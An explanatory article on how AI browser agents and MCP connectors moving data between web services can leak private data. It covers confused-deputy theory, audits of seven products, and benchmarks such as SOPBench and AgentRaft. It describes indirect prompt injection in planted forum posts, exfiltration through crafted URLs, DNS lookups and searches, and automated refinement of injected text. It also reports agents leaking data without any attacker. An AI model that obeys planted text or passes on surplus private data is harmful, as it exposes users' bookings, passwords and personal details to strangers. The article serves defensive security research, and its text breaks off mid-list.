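# AI agents that act across several web services: how combined data leaks and tasks are manipulated

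## What happens when an AI agent works across several web services?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop and can act as well as write. To carry out a task, it opens web pages, clicks, fills in forms or calls other software, then uses the result to choose the next step. It stops when the task is complete or when it needs something from the user.

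Many of the tasks people want to give AI agents involve more than one service. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on securing browser agents, describes a shopper who asks an agent to collect laptop specifications from several retailers and compile them in a note-taking app. For a more complex example, suppose a conference in Lisbon has accepted a researcher's talk, and she writes to her agent: "Find me a trip to the conference. The dates are in my mail. Check my calendar, see what people on the attendees' forum say about getting there and ask if anything is unclear, book the flight if it costs less than 400 euros, and tell the organisers when I arrive." The agent has to use four services: her mailbox, her calendar, an airline's website and a public forum. Different companies run these services, and only her request connects them.

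### The loop and the working context

The agent works through the errand in rounds, and every round has the same steps:

1. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts together an input. It contains the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, and everything the agent has observed and done so far.
2. The model processes this input and puts out one action, for instance a search of the mailbox for the word "accepted".
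3. The harness carries out the action.
4. The harness adds the result to the input, and the next round begins.

That input is the agent's working context, and it is the only information the model has about this task. After a dozen rounds, it contains the researcher's acceptance letter, two weeks of her appointments, a page of fares and a thread of forum posts, one after the other.

A web page usually enters the context in one of two forms. The harness may take a screenshot, and the model then specifies where on the screen to click. Or the harness may produce a text outline of the page, much like the one that screen-reading software uses. Zverev and colleagues show that a button appears in such an outline as a line like `button "Submit" [ref=e12]`, which the model presses by naming e12. Both forms lose the browser's record of which party's server supplied each frame on the page and what each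 element can do. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a third-party advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text in the flattened version. Content from different parties is therefore mixed together even on the first page the agent opens. Iqbal cites measurements that found third-party content on 92% of web pages, with 66 third parties on the median site among the top thousand.

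An agent keeps its context when it moves to another site. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an interaction history that records the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses at every step, so data from one page can stay available after the agent moves to the next. An agent could hardly work across sites without this history. To book a flight to a conference, for example, it has to remember the conference dates when it reaches the airline's site.

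Some products keep material for much longer than one task. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) built test pages on which a fictional Alice named an animal she likes. Towards the end of their experiments, they asked Comet, Perplexity's browser, for all of Alice's animals, and it listed seven, drawn from earlier pages and conversations. Three of the seven products they examined used saved chats across browser tabs in this way. When they asked ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to combine two tabs they had labelled for it, it sometimes answered with material from other pages it had visited, so a fact can remain in the context after the link to its source is lost.

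### Browser sessions and connectors

An agent can reach the researcher's accounts by two routes. The first is her browser. When she logs in to the airline's site, the site stores a small identifying file, called a cookie, in her browser, which sends it back with every later request. An agent working in the same browser acts within her session, so it needs no password of its own.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Comet. They asked each agent about pages that look different for each user, and every agent answered from the personalised version, though Atlas in its "Agent Mode" did so only after the user had switched it to a logged-in state. The agents differed far more in what they could do on a page. Firefox's agent received only the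 text that the browser sent when the user pressed a "Summarize page" button, and Copilot replied that it could not operate the page at all. Atlas in Agent Mode, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini typed into forms on request, though Gemini had gained that ability only in late January, with an update called Auto Browse.

Websites and browsers have long relied on a person being present, and this route removes that person. Iqbal lists several checks that depend on someone looking at the page and performing each action. Browsers let a page open a pop-up only after the user has clicked, ask before a site may use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window.

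The second route is a connector, which lets the agent's software exchange data with a service directly instead of through a web page. The user approves the connection, usually once, and an authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the software sends with each request. A token can grant less access than a logged-in browser session. Its "scopes" might let the holder read a calendar but not change it, whereas a session generally gives access to whatever the user can open.

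Most connectors of this kind now follow one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, that every new data source used to need its own custom integration. MCP replaces these with a common one. A service offers its data and functions through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to the server as a client. A request is a short message. An example in the project's announcement of the standard's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) specifies the method (`tools/call`), the tool (`search`) and the argument (the word "otters"). The server sends back a result, which the harness adds to the working context just as it would add a page.

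The Model Context Protocol includes rules meant to keep servers apart. Authorization is optional, but when a server uses it over the web, clients must send that server only tokens issued for it, and the server must reject any others. Clients should also request only the scopes they need, and ask for more when a server responds that their current scopes are insufficient. According to the protocol's architecture pages, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

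According to the same pages, the full conversation stays with the host, the application that runs the agent, and the host's jobs include "context aggregation across clients". The separation between servers therefore ends at the host. The researcher's calendar server has no token that would let it open her mailbox, but the model reads her calendar entries and mail together, and a token's scopes do not determine what the model may do with an appointment it has read. The July revision makes more use of this combined context. It dropped the protocol's own sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls now hands out an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. The project reports that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and carry it from tool to tool.

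Both kinds of agent are on the market in late 2026. For connectors, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory and claims that millions of people use them every day. It also reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the kits developers use to build MCP software, while the MCP project reported close to half a billion on the same day. Downloads reflect how much developers build with the standard and are a poor measure of how many people use the resulting software. Among browser agents, Iqbal names Comet, Dia, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome as current examples, and Wang and colleagues add ChatGPT Atlas and the open-source BrowserOS. What these products can do changes quickly, as it did when Gemini was updated in the middle of a study.

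### Origins and the same-origin policy

Web browsers have their own way of keeping services apart, and it is much older than agents. It rests on the notion of an origin, which Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, set down as an internet standard. An origin consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (such as http, or its encrypted version https), the host name, and the port, a number that picks out one channel on the host and that the browser fills in by default. Two pages share an origin only if all three parts match. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a page at `/dir/page.html` on the host `www.example.com`, which the browser fetches over http on port 80, and compare it with four others:

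| Scheme | Host name | Port | Page | Same origin as the first page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| http | www.example.com | 80 | /dir/page2.html | Yes |
| https | www.example.com | 443 | /dir/page.html | No, scheme and port differ |
| http | example.com | 80 | /dir/page.html | No, host name differs |
| http | www.example.com | 8080 | /dir/page.html | No, port differs |

The comparison is quite literal. To a person, the second and third rows are obviously the same website.

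Browsers use this comparison to enforce the same-origin policy. W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a page by one of the web's standards bodies, notes that there is strictly no single such policy, since the details differ between browser functions, but that they share the aim of letting people visit sites they do not trust without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. Wang and colleagues express the core of the policy as a formula. Let $o(w) = (\text{scheme}, \text{host}, \text{port})$ be the origin of a page $w$. When a page $w_k$ runs a script, which is program code that came with the page, the browser labels the script with $o(w_k)$. It labels the data of another page $w_s$ with $o(w_s)$. The browser lets the script access that data only if $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$.

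WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the standard that defines HTML, gives the example of code on a bank's site that tries to examine a charity's page. The browser throws a security error. Roesner and Kohlbrenner explain that the same-origin policy keeps two sites' pages from reading each other even when one site places the other's page in a frame within its own.

These restrictions have never applied to the user herself. The researcher could always copy the conference dates from her mail into the airline's search form, or paste her salary slip into the forum, and the browser would not check either transfer against the policy. The policy restricts code, on the assumption that a person who moves data by hand knows what she is moving and where it goes.

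An agent fits neither half of that arrangement because it is software, but the browser treats its clicks and keystrokes as the user's. It can therefore move data between sites without the user watching each transfer, breaking the separation of sites even though the policy works as designed. Researchers disagree on how to classify these transfers. Wang and colleagues treat them as automated, and so as violations unless the user has authorised them. Zverev and colleagues group copying between sites with the user-mediated flows that the policy never covered, and they stress that ordinary tasks require it. The second view seems closer to how people will use agents, since the researcher asked for a trip that her agent cannot arrange without moving data between sites. But her request covers only some transfers and does not specify which.

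The policy does not apply to connectors, because their requests do not come from scripts on a page. Separation between the services therefore depends on the tokens, which leave the gap already described.

### What the trip requires

The source of a transfer is where the data comes from, and the sink is where the agent writes or sends it. Wang and colleagues use these terms for web pages, but the terms fit connectors equally well. For example, a message that the agent reads in the mailbox is a source, and the text of an email that it sends is a sink. A cross-origin flow is any movement of data from a source on one origin to a sink on another, whether or not anyone wanted it. In the researcher's case, suppose that the agent reaches mail and calendar through connectors and the other two services through her browser.

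| Service | What the agent reads | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The acceptance letter with the dates and venue, a note from her department about the travel budget, and whatever else the search turns up | A message to the organisers with her arrival time |
| Calendar | Her appointments around the conference, among them a hospital visit | An entry for the flight |
| Airline site | Fares, her customer profile, the last digits of her saved card | Search dates, passenger details, the payment |
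| Public forum | Posts by strangers about airports, trains and hotels | A question, which anyone can read |

The researcher wants data to flow between several of these services. The agent should copy the conference dates from her mailbox and her free days from her calendar into the airline's search form. It should then add the flight times to her calendar and send them to the organisers. The name of the conference may appear in the forum question. Advice from the forum may affect which flight the agent picks, if several people write that the last train leaves the airport before midnight. A rule against all cross-origin flows would stop the errand at its second step.

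The researcher almost always wants to move much less information between services than the source contains. The airline needs to know that she cannot fly on Tuesday, but not why. The agent can tell the forum that someone lands late in the evening without giving her name, budget or booking code. A considerate human assistant would observe these limits without instructions, and the researcher has not written them down anywhere.

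A single service can also mix content that needs different treatment. Zverev and colleagues observe that one origin may serve the operator's own text, reviews by unknown users and confidential messages. The airline's site, for example, holds her card details and may also show what other passengers wrote about the hotel it recommends. This raises two concerns: confidentiality, which is about who receives data such as the details of her hospital visit, and integrity, which is about which content can steer an action. Forum posts by strangers may properly inform the choice of a flight, but they should not decide where her money goes.

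The most direct threat to integrity is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in content that the agent will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The method is indirect because the attacker never types into the user's chat and needs no access to her computer or accounts. Zverev and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. The attacker may run an entire website, post on a reputable site as an ordinary user, or control a third-party frame on someone else's page, such as an advertisement. In the researcher's case, the forum is the obvious place. Below a helpful answer about the night bus, an attacker might post a reply telling assistants that read the thread to include the traveller's full itinerary and booking code in their next post.

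Websites have good defences against program code planted in comments, but not against instructions written in plain English. Iqbal notes that the defences strip out markup that a browser might execute, and a plain English sentence contains none, so it passes through unchanged and has no effect until an agent reads it. The model cannot reliably tell that this sentence comes from a stranger and the trip request comes from the user, because both reach it as text in the same context. By then the context also contains the acceptance letter, the calendar and the booking, and the agent can post publicly.

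## How can one website use the agent to take data from another?

Suppose the reply planted below the night-bus answer works as its author intended. The researcher's agent has booked her flight and now opens the forum thread to ask about the last train from the airport. It reads the whole thread, including the planted reply, and then posts a question that contains her full itinerary and booking code. Anyone who opens the thread can copy them. The theft took three steps:

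1. The agent read private data on one service, and the data stayed in its working context.
2. On a second service, it met planted text and took it for an instruction.
3. It wrote the data in a place where the attacker could read it.

The researcher had asked the agent to book a flight, read the thread and post a question. Only the wording of the post was wrong, so a log of the pages opened and buttons pressed would look the same with or without the theft.

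The first two steps can also happen in the opposite order. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a report by the security company Trail of Bits on its tests of several products, describes an attack that begins when the user asks for a summary of a web page. Text planted on that page directs the agent to another site, where the user is logged in. The agent finds her name there and sends it to the attacker. This works because the browsers attach the user's cookies to requests that the agent makes on its own, so an attacker can also obtain data that the agent had no reason to read. The report gives no success rates, so it shows that such attacks worked on some products but not how often. It doesn't name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure.

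An attacker can also get the data out without a public post. In other tests by Trail of Bits, the agent put the stolen data into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it. The server receives the address, including the data, even if the page does not exist. Some browsers restricted which sites the agent could open, so the testers used addresses that began with the stolen data and ended in the name of a permitted site. The computer has to look up such an address over the network, and an observer can read the lookup if it is unencrypted. The testers also had the agent search Google for the data together with very rare words, because a website's owner can see which searches lead to the site.

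### Why the same-origin policy does not stop the theft

Under the same-origin policy, the browser compares two origins when a script on one page requests data from another. No script makes such a request in the theft of the booking code. The airline's page loads normally for a logged-in customer, and the agent reads it as she would. The code is then text in the agent's working context, with no origin attached. When the agent types it into the forum's reply box, the browser treats the keystrokes as the user's, and the code becomes part of the forum's page. If one of the forum's scripts then reads the box, the browser compares the forum's origin with itself and allows the access.

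Wang and colleagues compare the planted text to a script that runs on the agent instead of in the browser. They contrast it with cross-site scripting, an older attack that inserts code into a page of the targeted site. That code runs under the site's own origin, so it can read the site's data. The attacker therefore needs a flaw in the site that holds the data. With an agent, the attacker can plant the text on the site where the data ends up, and the airline's site may have no flaw. The airline can do little to prevent the theft, since it only showed a customer her own booking.

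Other protections fail for similar reasons. *Mind the Web* (2025), a paper on the security of agents that use the web, examines several, including the content security policy, with which a site restricts the scripts that may run on its pages. This policy does not stop the attack because the attacker injects no script. Passwords and login cookies do not help either. Older attacks had to steal or bypass them, but the agent already works inside the user's open sessions.

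Connectors leave the same gap, since a token for the researcher's mailbox has no bearing on what the agent later types into a forum.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, gave this kind of failure its name. It describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. The compiler was allowed to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for it to write debugging output to. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

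A confused deputy is a program that acts for others using its own authority, and that someone without that authority can misdirect. The compiler took the file name from the user and opened the file with its own permission, and nothing in the system linked the name to that permission. In the researcher's case, a stranger on a forum directs the agent to publish the booking code, and the agent has the authority to do so through her logged-in accounts.

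The compiler's problem is solved if the user hands over the permission to write to a file together with the file's name. The compiler can then open only the files that this user could have opened. Permissions of this kind are the "capabilities" in Hardy's subtitle, "why capabilities might have been invented".

It is much harder to do the same for an agent, because the software would have to identify whose words prompted each action. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He contrasts them with databases, which were vulnerable for years to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by passing the text separately from the command, so that the database never interprets it as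 one. A language model instead receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize certain instructions, or mark which parts are data, but David C regards these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself does not make.

He advises developers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix the flaw properly, but he does not claim to have proved that it is permanent. His argument is about the model itself, so it leaves open what the surrounding software could prevent.

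### Three conditions and four zones

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick way to tell whether an agent is open to this kind of theft. Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". His "lethal trifecta" consists of three capabilities:

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control,
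- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

An agent can be tricked into sending private data to an attacker if it can access that data, reads untrusted text, and can send data out. Without the third capability, planted text may still fool the agent, but the agent can't leak the data. Willison counts even loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click as a way to send data out.

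Willison worries most about people who combine tools themselves, a practice the Model Context Protocol encourages. A calendar connector that only reads appointments and a tool that fetches web pages may each be harmless alone. An agent that has both meets all three conditions, and neither tool's maker can see the combination. A single connector can also meet all three. He cites GitHub's, which could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

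The test's weakness is that nearly every useful agent fails it. The researcher's agent meets all three conditions before it starts, and it could not complete her errand otherwise. Finding where a theft might be interrupted requires tracing how the data moves. Trail of Bits offers a model for this that divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The first is the chat context, which includes the conversation and the software that runs the agent's loop. The second is third-party servers, chiefly those of the company that runs the language model. The third is the browsing origins, where each website is a separate zone for the user's data there. The fourth is the external network, which is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's sites.

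The model then names four ways in which data can cross between zones. Three of them correspond to Willison's conditions:

| Crossing | Direction | Willison's condition | On the trip to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | Untrusted content | The agent reads the planted reply |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a browsing origin into the chat context | Private data | The agent reads the booking |
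| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat context to the external network | External communication | The agent posts the booking code |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat context into a browsing origin | None | The agent fills in the airline's passenger form |

Different combinations of crossings allow different kinds of harm. With INJECTION alone, an attacker can put false information into the conversation. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker leak whatever the conversation already contains. An attacker who can also trigger CTX_IN can fetch data from the user's other accounts. The fourth crossing, which Willison's test leaves out, covers changes to those accounts and therefore allows forged actions. Even without an attacker, when a company other than the user runs the language model, private data that enters the chat context is sent to that company's servers.

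The zones overlap at the forum, which is a browsing origin where the researcher has an account and also a place where the attacker can read. Trail of Bits allows for this overlap by counting any tool that interacts with web pages as a possible CTX_OUT. In one of its tests, the testers sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked the agent to summarise her Instagram page or her latest message. The agent collected names of her contacts or snippets of her messages, and according to the testers it could return them through the same Instagram chat if it had a tool for typing on the page. The data would then never leave the site, so comparing origins would not reveal the leak. Zverev and colleagues raise the same objection to proposals that would simply extend the same-origin policy to agents.

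### What seven products let their agents read

One website can take data from another in this way only if the agent can read both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, checked this in their audit of seven products in early 2026. In their test pages about Alice's animals, they wrote that she liked cats on one page and that she liked horses on a second page, which appeared in a frame inside the first. The framed page came from the same domain in one version and from a different domain in the other. The researchers then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If it mentioned horses, it had read the frame. They tested other browser tabs in the same way, with koalas.

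Atlas appears twice in the results because the researchers tested it with and without Agent Mode. The last column shows what happened when the researchers asked the agent to follow a page's instructions, which told it to type something into the page's text fields.

| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Reads a masked password field | Types what the page instructs |
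|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
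| Comet | Yes | No | No | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read frames both from the page's own origin and from other origins. The other products read neither kind. The same-origin policy treats the two kinds differently, but none of the products did.

The pattern for tabs is different. Copilot, which seemed not to detect frames in a page, read tabs from other origins without asking. Brave, Gemini and Claude for Chrome read them only if the user had added the tab to the request. Comet read a second tab only if it came from the same origin as the first. Claude for Chrome also read text scrolled out of view in a frame only if the frame came from the page's own origin. It is hard to see a common principle in these results, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that how agents fit into browser security is not yet settled.

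Browsers show a password as dots to hide it from anyone looking over the user's shoulder, but Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read the characters behind the dots. A theft could therefore include a password that the user had typed but not yet sent. Those two agents, and Atlas outside Agent Mode, also read text that the page's code hid from view, so an attacker could give them instructions that the user would not see.

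A "no" in the table can mean either that the software never gave the model the content or that the model received it and declined to use it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded only what each agent did, so they often could not tell which had happened. They could tell that Firefox leaves out the frames, because the browser displays the text it sends to the model. Copilot's answers suggested a similar limit. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials but later stopped, which suggests that the model's behaviour changed. When Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused to follow the page's instructions, the researchers attributed it to the models' training.

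A "no" is more reliable when the software withholds a frame than when the model declines a request. If the software withholds a frame, no wording can make the agent reveal what is in it. A model that declines one request may comply with a better-written one, and the researchers did not try to write sophisticated attacks. They recorded a "yes" after one success in any trial and a "no" after the agent failed in at least three attempts, each in a fresh conversation, so they could have missed something an agent does only rarely.

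### The demonstration on ChatGPT Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole theft on one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. The user visits the attacker's page, which displays a page from another site in a frame, and asks the agent only for a summary. The agent reads both pages and follows instructions planted in the attacker's page to type the summary, including the contents of the frame, into a text box. The box belongs to a form that submits itself and sends the data to the attacker's server.

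This version works only if the other site allows its pages to appear in frames and the browser sends that site's cookies when loading them. The researchers note that because of such restrictions, frames on the modern web generally contain no secrets. They were more concerned about the reverse case, which also worked on Atlas, in which the attacker controls only the frame and takes data from the page around it. For example, an advertisement displayed next to someone's mailbox could take data from the mailbox.

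Roesner and Kohlbrenner informed all seven vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent replies that the researchers describe as thoughtful. The demonstrations used simplified planted text, and OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete, working prompt injection. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not answered when the paper was written, though the researchers' later FAQ lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied.

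OpenAI's objection is fair about the likelihood of the attack, since the demonstration does not show how often Atlas would obey realistic planted text on an ordinary website. But the researchers were asking what would stop the theft if the agent did obey, and on Atlas nothing did. They found the same preconditions in Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, although they had no working injection for those three. In all four products, the separation between sites depended entirely on the model's resistance to planted text.

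### How often the theft succeeds

SOPBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, measures resistance to this kind of data theft. It pairs ten kinds of source, which hold the data, with five kinds of sink, where stolen data can end up, making 50 pairings. The sources are online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, personnel portals, document stores, health insurers and pharmacies. The sinks imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms.

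In each run, the user first gives the agent an ordinary task on the source page that involves private data, then moves to the sink page and gives it another ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has planted a request for the data from the first task where the second task will lead the agent, for example in the comment it is supposed to answer. On Google Forms, the attacker may own the whole form, while on a site like GitHub he can only post as a user. He can test his text on the agent beforehand and see its actions and reasoning, but he does not know how it works internally.

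Wang and colleagues tested five agents: the older research systems SeeAct and VisualWebArena, the open-source browser BrowserOS, and the commercial products Comet and Atlas. On the three open systems, they ran each pairing 100 times with each model. They ran each pairing only three times on Comet and Atlas, where they had to operate the browser by hand.

A control used the same kind of two-page sequence as the open BrowserOS setup, but without the planted text, and showed no leaks. In a different setup, however, agents did leak data without an attacker.

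 The leaks in the main test can therefore be put down to the planted text.

The leak rate depended heavily on the sink. With the model GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked the data to Google Forms in 98% of runs on average over the ten sources, compared with 54% for X, 45% for Discord and 20% for Reddit. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap, but two features of their design probably contribute. A planted request for personal details looks normal in a form, which exists to collect information, whereas a booking code is out of place in a Reddit comment. The attacker can also control an entire form, but only one post in a thread. The order of the other sinks varied. On Atlas, the attack succeeded in 20 of 30 runs with Reddit and 12 of 30 with GitHub, so Reddit should not be considered safer in general.

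The success rate depended on both the model and the agent built around it. In BrowserOS, data theft from an airline page to Reddit succeeded in 47% of runs with the small GPT-5.4-mini, 34% with OpenAI's o3 and 11% with GPT-5.4. But when the data was sent to X, the average success rate with GPT-5.4 was 54% in BrowserOS, 61% in VisualWebArena and 95% in SeeAct. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer agents have stronger safeguards, and note that BrowserOS's standing instructions include a warning about prompt injection. A more capable model may make better use of such a warning, though the benchmark did not test this separately.

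Each pairing was run only three times on the commercial products, so individual results mean little. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs in about one pairing in 16. The totals over all 50 pairings are more informative. The attack succeeded in 99 of 150 runs on Atlas with GPT-5.5. On Comet, it succeeded in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It almost never failed on either product when Google Forms was the sink.

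The figures so far are for planted text that the researchers wrote by hand, but on the three open systems they also used software to improve it. One language model wrote several versions of the text, and the software tested each on the agent through the whole task. A second model scored the results and diagnosed why versions failed, and the first model used the best versions and the diagnoses to write new ones. With GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, this raised the average for Reddit from 20% to about 54%, and for Discord from 45% to 64%. In SeeAct with o3, thefts from an airline page to Reddit rose from 42% to 84%. The largest gains came where the handwritten text had done badly, so a low rate against handwritten text is weak evidence that an agent is safe. The benchmark has no comparable figures for Comet or Atlas, because the method needs too many runs to carry out by hand.

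Some features of the benchmark's design tend to make these rates lower than they would be outside the laboratory, and others tend to make them higher. A run counts as a success only if the agent writes exactly the data that the attacker asked for. A paraphrase or half of an address counts as a failure, so the benchmark underestimates how much data leaks. Zverev and colleagues point out that it also leaves out thefts within a single site, like the one on Instagram.

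The test conditions, however, favor the attacker. The user always visits his page right after handling private data, and he plants text requesting the data she has just used in the place where her next task leads. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. The percentages therefore estimate how often a theft succeeds once a well-placed attacker has met a suitable victim, and they don't measure how often such encounters happen.

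The pages are also artificial. GPT-5.4 generated most of them, which avoided using real users' data but may have made them simpler than real websites. Wang and colleagues checked this on a small scale by testing BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages, with three kinds of source and three kinds of sink. With GPT-5.4, the success rate of thefts from email to X rose from 27% on the generated pages to 58% on the saved copies, while the rate for thefts from airlines to X fell from 55% to 40%. Using real pages therefore did not consistently reduce theft in this test, but saved copies lack the changing content and account checks of live sites.

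## Does data leak between services without hidden instructions?

The researcher's data can still end up where she would not want it even if the forum thread contains no planted reply. An agent may pass on private text because the request seems to cover it, because a tool returned it together with something useful, or because a form has a field for it. A filter that searches pages for planted commands cannot catch these leaks, since the pages contain none.

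### Summarising a page with another page inside it

The clearest case comes from the SOPBench tests. Wang and colleagues put a page from one site, such as an email account or an airline, in a frame inside a page from another site, such as X or GitHub. They planted no hidden instructions on either page. The user asked the agent in BrowserOS to summarise the page and write the summary into a text box on it. In every run, with all three models and all nine pairings of sites, the agent also read the frame and typed data from it into the box.

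The user sees both pages in one window, so the leak is easy to overlook. But the outer site's scripts can read the data once it is in the text box, even before the user presses a button.

The agent leaked nothing in the control runs, where it visited the two sites one after the other. The data was in its working context in both setups, so the difference probably comes from what the agent was asked to do. It had to include the frame to summarize the whole page, but it had no reason to mention an insurance claim it had read about earlier when replying to a comment.

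Neither result estimates everyday risk. The summary request could easily cause a leak, and Wang and colleagues tried it only in BrowserOS. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that frames on today's web rarely hold secrets. The finding of no leaks between separate visits comes from pairs of unrelated tasks, whereas the parts of the researcher's errand are related. To tell the organisers when she arrives, the agent has to go back to her booking, where the arrival time appears next to the booking code, the fare and the last digits of her card.

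### Tools that return more than the task needs

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asked an agent to take the payment date and amount from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The function that reads files returned the whole record, and the agent emailed the card number and security code as well. Lin and colleagues call this data over-exposure and define it as a set:

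$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

Here $D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved, $D_{trans}$ is what it sent, $D_{int}$ is what the user meant to send, and $D_{nec}$ is what the receiving function needs. Over-exposed data is anything the agent retrieved and sent that the user did not mean to send and the function did not need. In the message to the organisers, the arrival time belongs to $D_{int}$ and the researcher's name arguably to $D_{nec}$. A booking code in the same message would be over-exposed.

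To find out how often this happens, Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from MCP.so, a marketplace for agent tools, and sorted them by purpose. They then built four agents for the most common purposes: office work, software development, social platforms and data analysis. The agents had 121 functions in total, so the test covers far fewer tools than the collection.

Their software, also called AgentRaft, first maps which functions can feed data to which others by comparing data types and then asking a language model whether the connection makes sense. It then searches this map for routes, or "call chains", from functions that read user data to functions that send data to outsiders, and it found 608. For each chain, a model writes requests, usually five, that ask the agent to send only certain fields. The agents, all running on GPT-5.1, carried out these requests on invented records while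 the software logged what they sent. Three other models then voted on whether each extra field was necessary, guided by the privacy laws of the European Union, California and China.

| Unit | With over-exposure | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call chains (at least one request leaked) | 347 | 608 | 57% |
| Requests | 1,158 | 3,035 | 38% |
| Data fields sent, in leaking requests only | 1,803 | 2,756 | 65% |

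Of the three figures, the 38% is closest to a user's risk on a single request. A chain had several chances to leak, which raises the 57%. The 65% excludes requests without a leak, so it measures how severe leaks were when they occurred.

The leaks were also concentrated in certain chains. If each request had leaked independently with a probability of 38%, about 91% of chains would have leaked at least once in five tries. Only 57% did, and those chains leaked on about two thirds of their requests. Much therefore depends on which functions the agent combines and what they return, which developers can change.

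Lin and colleagues checked the vote by hand on 400 leaking requests. About 97% of the fields the vote flagged were surplus, and it missed about 2% of the surplus fields. It is less certain how well the setup represents real use, because software wrote the requests to exercise particular chains and all four agents used the same model. The researchers could not test commercial agents this way because they had no access to those products' internal logs.

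### Giving the agent less to pass on

These agents violate data minimisation, the principle in privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that organisations should use only the personal data that a purpose requires. The principle can apply at more than one point in an agent's work. *PrivacySkills* (2026) separates research on what agents disclose from research on what they acquire. Among the tools it lists, AirGapAgent filters a user's data before the agent sees it, and ToolMinimize rewrites the agent's request to a tool just before the agent sends it. Lin and colleagues suggest splitting broad functions into narrow ones, so that a request for a payment date returns only the date.

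Filtering early has an advantage over checking outgoing text, because an agent can also disclose information through its clicks. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each of the 180 tasks mixed a shopping request with irrelevant details about the user. In one example, a recently divorced person with diabetes wants glucose test strips. The shop can log both what an agent types and what it clicks, so the agent could reveal the divorce by typing "for recently divorced women" into the search box, or by searching only for the strips and then clicking a filter for divorce party supplies.

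In 1,080 runs with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, Roh and colleagues found about five times as many disclosures through clicks, scrolling and similar actions as through typed text. That ratio needs some caution because a language model did the counting, and it was given the user's full request with the irrelevant details marked. A shop sees only the clicks and might not draw the same conclusion from them.

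More encouragingly, task success rose by up to 17.9% when the researchers removed the irrelevant details before the agent started (minimisation). In these shopping tasks, protecting privacy did not make the agent less useful.

### Forms that ask for what the user left out

An agent given less information may not have every detail a website requests. Suppose the researcher gives her agent a one-page summary of the trip instead of access to her mailbox, and the airline's form has a field for the reference of an earlier booking, which is not in the summary. The agent could leave the field blank, ask her, or look for the reference in her customer account, where she is logged in.

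Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, study this situation by distinguishing the sources an agent is authorised to use, $L$, from more sensitive sources that it can nevertheless reach, $H$. An information gap is a field $g$ on the form that the agent can fill from $H$ but not from $L$. A website operator can exploit such a gap in three stages:

1. The form asks for the missing item, and the agent goes to a source in $H$ to find it.
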